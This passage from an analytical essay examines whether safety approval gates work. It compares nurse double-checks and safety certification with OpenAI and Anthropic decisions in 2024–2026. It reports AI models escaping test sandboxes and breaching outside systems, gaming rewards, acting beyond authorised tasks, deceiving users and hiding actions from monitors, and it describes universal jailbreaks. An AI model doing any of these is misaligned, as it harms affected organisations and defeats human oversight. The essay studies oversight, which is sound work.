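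Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. When the rules required a double-check, almost all the checks were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and they made no clear difference to the number of errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it. A nurse who asks for a second opinion probably has a doubt in mind, which gives the colleague something to look for. More careful nurses may also ask more often, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference.

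Double-checks were ineffective in one medical simulation and mostly skipped in another. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, double-checks by two nurses stopped none of the 29 errors that were still correctable. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong but still missed the mistake. Resuscitations are unusually stressful, so this may be close to the worst case. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors* noticed most of the dangers without relying on the formal double-check. They correctly handled a median of six out of eight hazards but performed a median of only one of the check's seven items.

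Comparisons between hospitals can mislead. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk medicines had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked the preparation of all medicines. Units with no double-check fell in between, and didn't differ significantly from those that checked everything. Checking some medicines seems unlikely to be worse than checking none. Units with many errors may have introduced checks in response, or units that check may notice and report more errors.

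### Certified safety systems

Companies can also ask an outside auditor to certify their whole system for managing workplace safety. The standard OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, required certain processes and procedures but did not set a maximum number of injuries. Some AI frameworks similarly specify who must review a model but not how much risk is acceptable.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) uses certification companies' private records and injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to compare certified organisations with others of similar size in the same industry. BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* puts the advantage of adopting the standard at 20%, but BSI sells certification and so has an interest in promoting that figure.

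*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that safety improved more than expected after certification. The improvement was larger where operations were complex and where a fault in one part could quickly affect others. Advanced AI development has both features, so this finding is mildly encouraging.

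Selection could explain some of the benefit of certification. A company that has just hired a good safety director may be more likely to seek certification and also have fewer injuries, and matching companies by size and industry doesn't remove this problem. But certification should also be more useful here than in the Nimrod case, because workplace injuries are frequent enough for managers to see whether their procedures work. If injuries rise at a certified company, its managers have clear evidence of a problem. An AI company that has completed its framework might get no such warning that its model is dangerous.

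### What separates scrutiny from reliance

A second signature is most useful when the signer has evidence not selected by the first signer. NASA's senior reviewers read the project's conclusions, and in a primed check the second nurse hears the first nurse's answer before checking. In both cases, an early error can pass through every later stage even if the people there are conscientious.

Signers also need questions specific enough for the answer to reveal a problem. A surgical team asked "Has the patient received antibiotics in the last hour?" may have to admit that the answer is no, and can then act at once. "Is the Nimrod safe?" made it easy for reviewers to repeat what they already believed. Even good questions do little when people expect nothing to be wrong. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists low perceived risk among the main reasons nurses skip checks, along with interruptions,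 heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

The authority of safety staff also matters, as it did for risk officers at banks. If their office's budget depends on the launch schedule, safety staff may see the problem and still be unable to insist on a test.

These studies don't show that formal approval generally weakens judgement. The Haynes hospitals probably became more attentive, and certified manufacturers may have too. Where approval failed, it usually added confidence without adding much scrutiny. This differs a little from anti-lock brakes, where drivers gave up part of a real improvement, because reviewers who rely on one another may produce no improvement in the first place.

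None of the studies involved AI company staff. NASA is the closest comparison because its engineers, like AI developers, worked with a new and poorly understood technology, were under pressure to launch, and had too few disasters to learn from. Hospital checks take minutes, whereas an AI safety committee may have days to read a report, which gives its members more opportunity to think for themselves.

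### Three signatures for Heron

Suppose Heron needs approval from the evaluation team, the safety committee and the chief executive, and the model has a serious flaw, such as a dangerous ability that appears only with an unusual scaffold. If the three tested the model separately, each would have a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%.

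In practice, the committee and the chief executive mostly read the evaluation team's report. If the team missed the flaw, it won't be in the report, and each later reader might have only a 10% chance of suspecting it. The chance that Heron passes with the flaw is then 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32%, only somewhat lower than the 40% chance with the evaluation team alone.

| How the three approvers work | Chance that all miss the flaw |
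|---|---|
| Each tests the model separately | 6% |
| The committee has its own testers, and the executive reads reports | 14% |
| The committee and the executive read the team's report | 32% |
| The same, and the team takes less care because others will review its work | 41% |

In the last row, the evaluation team's chance of finding the flaw has fallen from 60% to 50%, perhaps because its members are busy and know that two more reviews will follow. That small drop is enough to make three signatures slightly less likely to catch the flaw than one. These invented numbers illustrate why the first reviewer's diligence matters so much when everyone else depends on it.

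Giving the committee its own testers helps far more than adding a fourth reader. The testers should work from the model itself and try to find what the evaluation team missed, without seeing the team's score. Outside assessors can do this if they have enough access and time. If they only comment on the company's report, they are like a second nurse who is told the first nurse's result before checking it.

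The company can also ask each approver to sign a different statement. If they all sign a page marked "approved", each can later say, as Weeks did, that someone else had looked into it. The evaluation team could instead certify that it knows of no stronger scaffold than those it tested. The committee could state the probability that Heron has crossed the High threshold, with each member writing down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. The chief executive could state how much risk the company is accepting and why the launch is worth it.

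Separate signatures won't prevent normalisation of deviance, which happens across a series of releases. The company might release Heron after a score of 61% because of the faulty answer keys. If the next model scores 66%, staff could report this as a modest increase over a model that has caused no trouble. If the one after that scores 72%, they could report it as "in line with recent releases". Each comparison would be accurate, but the company would have moved well past its original threshold of 60% without deciding that 72% is safe.

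Developers can have good reasons to raise a threshold, for example if researchers learn that the test overstates what a model can do in a real laboratory. NASA, by contrast, kept raising its limit without understanding why the seals were burning. A report could therefore show the original threshold next to every new score, with each reason for exceeding it, and someone not involved in the earlier approvals could judge whether those reasons still hold. Any result outside the range staff predicted should also count as evidence that they don't understand the model well enough, even if it caused no harm.

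Companies could measure diffusion of responsibility directly by planting errors in practice reports. One report might omit a scaffold that raised the score, and another might draw a conclusion that its data don't support. The company would tell a random half of the reviewers that they were the only reviewer, and the other half that two colleagues would also read the report. If the first group caught 60% of the errors and the second caught 40%, about 100 reviews in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

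## What AI companies decided when a gate and a launch conflicted

AI companies have already had to decide what to do when a gate conflicted with a launch or a training run. Between May 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI rushed one round of tests, disputed the meaning of one rule, delayed one model and shelved another. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some training after security incidents. It helps to compare these decisions by what the framework required, what staff found, what pressure they were under, what the company did, and who gave the account.

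### A week of testing for GPT-4o

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and released GPT-4o the following May. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the company fitted the new tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the leadership, and one person said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

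A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests said staff had completed all of them on a compressed schedule and that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

These accounts are compatible, because a team with one week can finish every test on its list and still try very few ways of drawing out a model's full ability. A bad result would also have been more awkward for staff to report with a party already scheduled. The case gives some support to the view that gates distort assessments, although nobody has shown that the tests missed a danger. OpenAI also held back the model's voice feature until the autumn for more safety testing, so staff could still delay part of a launch.

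### A disputed safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company believed it had finally pulled ahead in the race to build AI that writes software.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that staff had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High. But it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests, so staff could not rule High out and applied the safeguards against misuse. An adviser who wanted to avoid the High designation could have cited the tests' acknowledged weaknesses.

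The dispute was about a different safeguard. A table in OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires protections against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity is used at large scale inside the company. In the next column, which describes the danger these protections address, one sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant to require the protections only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

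Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have admitted departing from its plan or updated it before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

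The column that lists the required safeguards does not make them conditional on autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the mention of autonomy helps explain why a model with cyber skills would need these protections. OpenAI also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so staff relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including the Safety Advisory Group's. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work.

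OpenAI staff applied the safeguards when they could not rule out High cyber capability, but left out the disputed safeguard when they could not properly measure autonomy. Following the strict reading would have been burdensome, because OpenAI checked its staff's use of the model only after the fact and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for the report the safeguard involves.

This looks like a distorted assessment of what the rule meant rather than of what the model could do. OpenAI may still have been sincere about its original intention, and it invited the challenge by publishing the problem on the day of release. Drafts and emails from 2025 could show what the people who wrote the sentence meant. SB 53 may make such disputes more common, since a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has more reason to prefer the loosest reading of an unclear rule.

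OpenAI also had to decide whether its misuse filter was good enough. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one part of it and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the hired testers' jailbreaks "not blocking" because it had other layers of protection and planned to fix the weaknesses. It may have been right, since attackers would also have had to avoid account monitoring and bans. But the framework set no numerical standard, so staff could decide for themselves whether six was too many.

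### From a partial halt to a release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the July models seemed to have reached that level. OpenAI did not answer questions about the rating and pointed to a review it was conducting. Johnston admitted that the definition of Critical left room for argument, because it covers exploits "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the July ones qualified.

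On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework.

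OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical, so the framework did not require development to stop altogether, though a reader might have expected it to. The framework also allows work to resume after a halt once the company has *specified* suitable safeguards, which can be much quicker than building them. On paper, OpenAI could therefore trigger a halt and then end it itself by writing a document.

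In practice, OpenAI did more than that. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra training runs and tests were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

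OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical on 1 September and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

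OpenAI was under pressure to hurry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that Anthropic had just insisted it did not need to slow down. OpenAI still accepted a delay and built new safeguards, which is good evidence that frameworks make staff more careful.

The gate also allowed OpenAI to release Astra, the most dangerous cyber model it had rated. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of its earlier level. If risk were proportional to that share, the release would have lowered the risk OpenAI accepted only if Astra without safeguards was less than about five times as dangerous as Sol without safeguards. OpenAI had other safeguards, so the true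 threshold could be higher, but it has not published an estimate of how much more dangerous Astra was.

OpenAI also called Astra "our most aligned model to date" based on its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute later found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two sets of tests may have measured different behaviour, but a developer that designs its own alignment tests can easily miss the situations in which its model does badly.

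### Halts that no threshold required

OpenAI's first pauses came before the finding about Astra. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. In August OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident.

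Anthropic also halted work after incidents. In July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It attributes none of these halts to a capability threshold. The company's February rewrite had already dropped most of its commitment to pause, so no gate seems to have required this caution.

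Staff at Anthropic had also stopped work before any of these incidents became public. In February they discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April they froze changes to training environments (the sets of tasks models learn from) for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job.

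If engineers will throw away training because they dislike what they see, a company with no framework would also have some of the caution that people credit to frameworks. However, Anthropic's staff had worked under a framework for more than two years by the time of these decisions, which may have shaped what they noticed.

Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A long queue gives reviewers a reason to dismiss a warning even if they don't care about the launch date. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

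### Whether trusted isolation encouraged riskier tests

Staff often have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task. A framework that requires testing without safeguards therefore creates some risk. Companies try to limit this risk by running the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

Both companies relied heavily on these sandboxes. Anthropic admitted that the configuration of the test environment had largely been its "single layer of defense". It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It later concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the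 Hugging Face incident, and staff had therefore tested the models with less protection than customers' use would have had.

Risk compensation predicts this, since people who trust one barrier may see less need for a second. The missing monitors are better evidence of risk compensation than the missing refusals, because staff had to turn off refusals to get a useful measurement but could have kept monitoring the model.

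Monitoring is expensive, so the companies may instead have been trying to save money, or they may not have thought of monitoring. In the incident the UK AI Security Institute reported, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so misplaced trust in a sandbox can't explain that incident. To establish risk compensation, researchers would need to know whether staff chose more dangerous tests, or watched tests less, in the environments they trusted most. Neither company has published that comparison.

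Relying on one barrier becomes more dangerous as the number of tests grows. If a company uses 50 test environments and each has a 2% chance of an undetected opening to the internet, the chance that at least one is open is about 64%. A second check that catches nine out of ten openings would lower that to about 10%.

The tests may also have reassured staff too much. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour. These should help catch a repeat of the incidents, but a new kind of failure could pass them just as easily.

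### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI restarted its largest delayed training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, the company had said staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. This alert may have had a lower priority, but if it did not, staff took far longer to stop the run than the procedure allowed.

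OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and they found several ways out, including through previously unknown software flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

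The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described further weaknesses found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to test and when the results were good enough, and outsiders could not judge the restart until three weeks later.

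OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

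Jain said staff had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to carry on without permission. They gave up a product improvement for safety, just before an event where announcing it would have been useful.

This is the clearest public case of staff accepting less risk than they could have. It's less clear that the framework was responsible, because Jain referred to a bar for alignment rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI also had less to lose than it seems, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new flagship to sell. A company whose only competitive model had failed the same tests would have had much more reason to dispute the results.

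### Tests before internal use

A gate at launch comes too late for some of these risks, because the July and September incidents at OpenAI involved unreleased models. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers whether outside safety tests took place before or after staff widely used a model internally. One developer said before, another said after, and a third had completed outside tests for cyberattacks and certain kinds of deceptive behaviour before internal use, but not its other outside tests.

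The companies' rules varied as much as their practice. One developer required the same risk management for internal use as for release, while another had no formal requirements for internal use. These are a few companies' descriptions of themselves, so they show that practice differed but not how common each approach was.

OpenAI answered by citing its rule for models at the Critical level. It had no such models at the time and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, after warning that Astra might be at the Critical level, it still described revising the framework to cover such models as future work. When it released Astra in September, OpenAI reported that it had added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This puts a gate at the stage where the incidents had happened, but no gate can come before every use, because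 evaluating a model requires running it.

### What staff have said

Karnofsky's explanation of how frameworks make people careful depends on everyone in the company knowing the goal. But in 2025 a former OpenAI employee said that safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. An engineer in that position can't remind a colleague of a commitment or notice that the company is about to break one.

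Staff at several companies raised related concerns in a report that Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes Gladstone's interviews with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person at an unnamed company worried about what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" stemming from a wish not to slow down. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices judged that the company was adjusting its models to pass evaluations. Gladstone warned that relying too much on evaluations could give developers a "false sense of security".

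Such testimony is especially relevant to distorted assessments, because outsiders rarely see how a company prepares for a test. But the people quoted are anonymous, no published evidence lets readers check their claims, and employees with complaints are more likely to talk than contented ones. The report also appeared in March 2024, before most companies had a framework. The people it quotes described evaluations and attitudes in general, so their accounts can't show whether the later gates improved either.

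### What prompted each decision

The decisions had different causes, and some had more than one.

| Decision | Most likely prompt | View it favours | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week testing of GPT-4o | Launch date | Distorted assessment, weakly | Unnamed staff |
| High cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex | Written threshold | More careful staff | OpenAI |
| No misalignment safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex | Unclear rule, costly to read strictly | Distorted assessment | OpenAI and its critics |
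| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Incident | Earlier overconfidence | OpenAI |
| Delay and restricted release of Astra | Written threshold, soon after an incident | More careful staff, perhaps with some risk compensation | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's August halts | Incidents | Earlier overconfidence | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident | Earlier overconfidence | OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | More careful staff | OpenAI |

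The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest example of a threshold affecting a decision, because staff applied safeguards on uncertain evidence without a known incident forcing them to. Astra's delay was larger but harder to attribute to a threshold. OpenAI issued its warning less than a month after the Hugging Face attack and two weeks after outside experts had publicly asked why its models were not at Critical, so it might have slowed Astra down anyway. The framework at least gave those experts a published definition to hold the company to, even if staff would not have acted on it unprompted.

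Some outside pressure favoured caution. The planned share sales gave both companies a reason to launch, but another public incident could have hurt those sales. In September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development, which would have made it awkward for OpenAI to release a model that had just failed OpenAI's own tests. Some of the caution over GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have been concern for the company's reputation. Karnofsky would still count that as the framework working, because he thinks embarrassment is much of what makes a framework effective.

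The pauses that followed incidents reflect less well on frameworks. Frameworks are meant to make a company act before anything goes wrong, but these companies strengthened their sandboxes and monitoring after models had already reached other people's systems. The staff involved took the problem seriously once they knew about it, but until then they seem to have accepted more risk than they realised.

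### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Outsiders learn about a gate decision when a company announces it, an employee leaks it or something goes wrong. Companies have good reason to announce a delay, because it makes them look responsible, but little reason to disclose that advisers argued over a doubtful result and then approved the launch.

Suppose a company faces 40 close decisions like the one about Heron, and delays 20 models and releases 20. If it announces 80% of the delays, and outsiders learn that 20% of the releases were close decisions, the public record will include 16 delays and four releases. The company will appear to have delayed the model in four out of five close decisions, when it did so in half of them.

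A list of public conflicts can also understate how well gates work. Journalists write about disputes and accidents, and rarely about a team that built a safeguard early and passed its gate on time, which is the kind of success a forcing function should produce.

Incidents can also stay hidden. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the companies had not looked for these cases, many would probably never have become known, and the decisions that led to them would have looked safe.

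Public statements can mislead too. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. Nolan (2026) describes this as the second such disclosure by a leading AI company. The pause probably overlapped with the earlier statement, so anyone relying on the two companies' announcements at the time would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

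Every case here comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish unusually detailed accounts of their decisions. Other developers may have had fewer conflicts between gates and launches, or may have settled them privately. If developers published a yearly count of all gate decisions, including the doubtful results they let through, readers could tell which.
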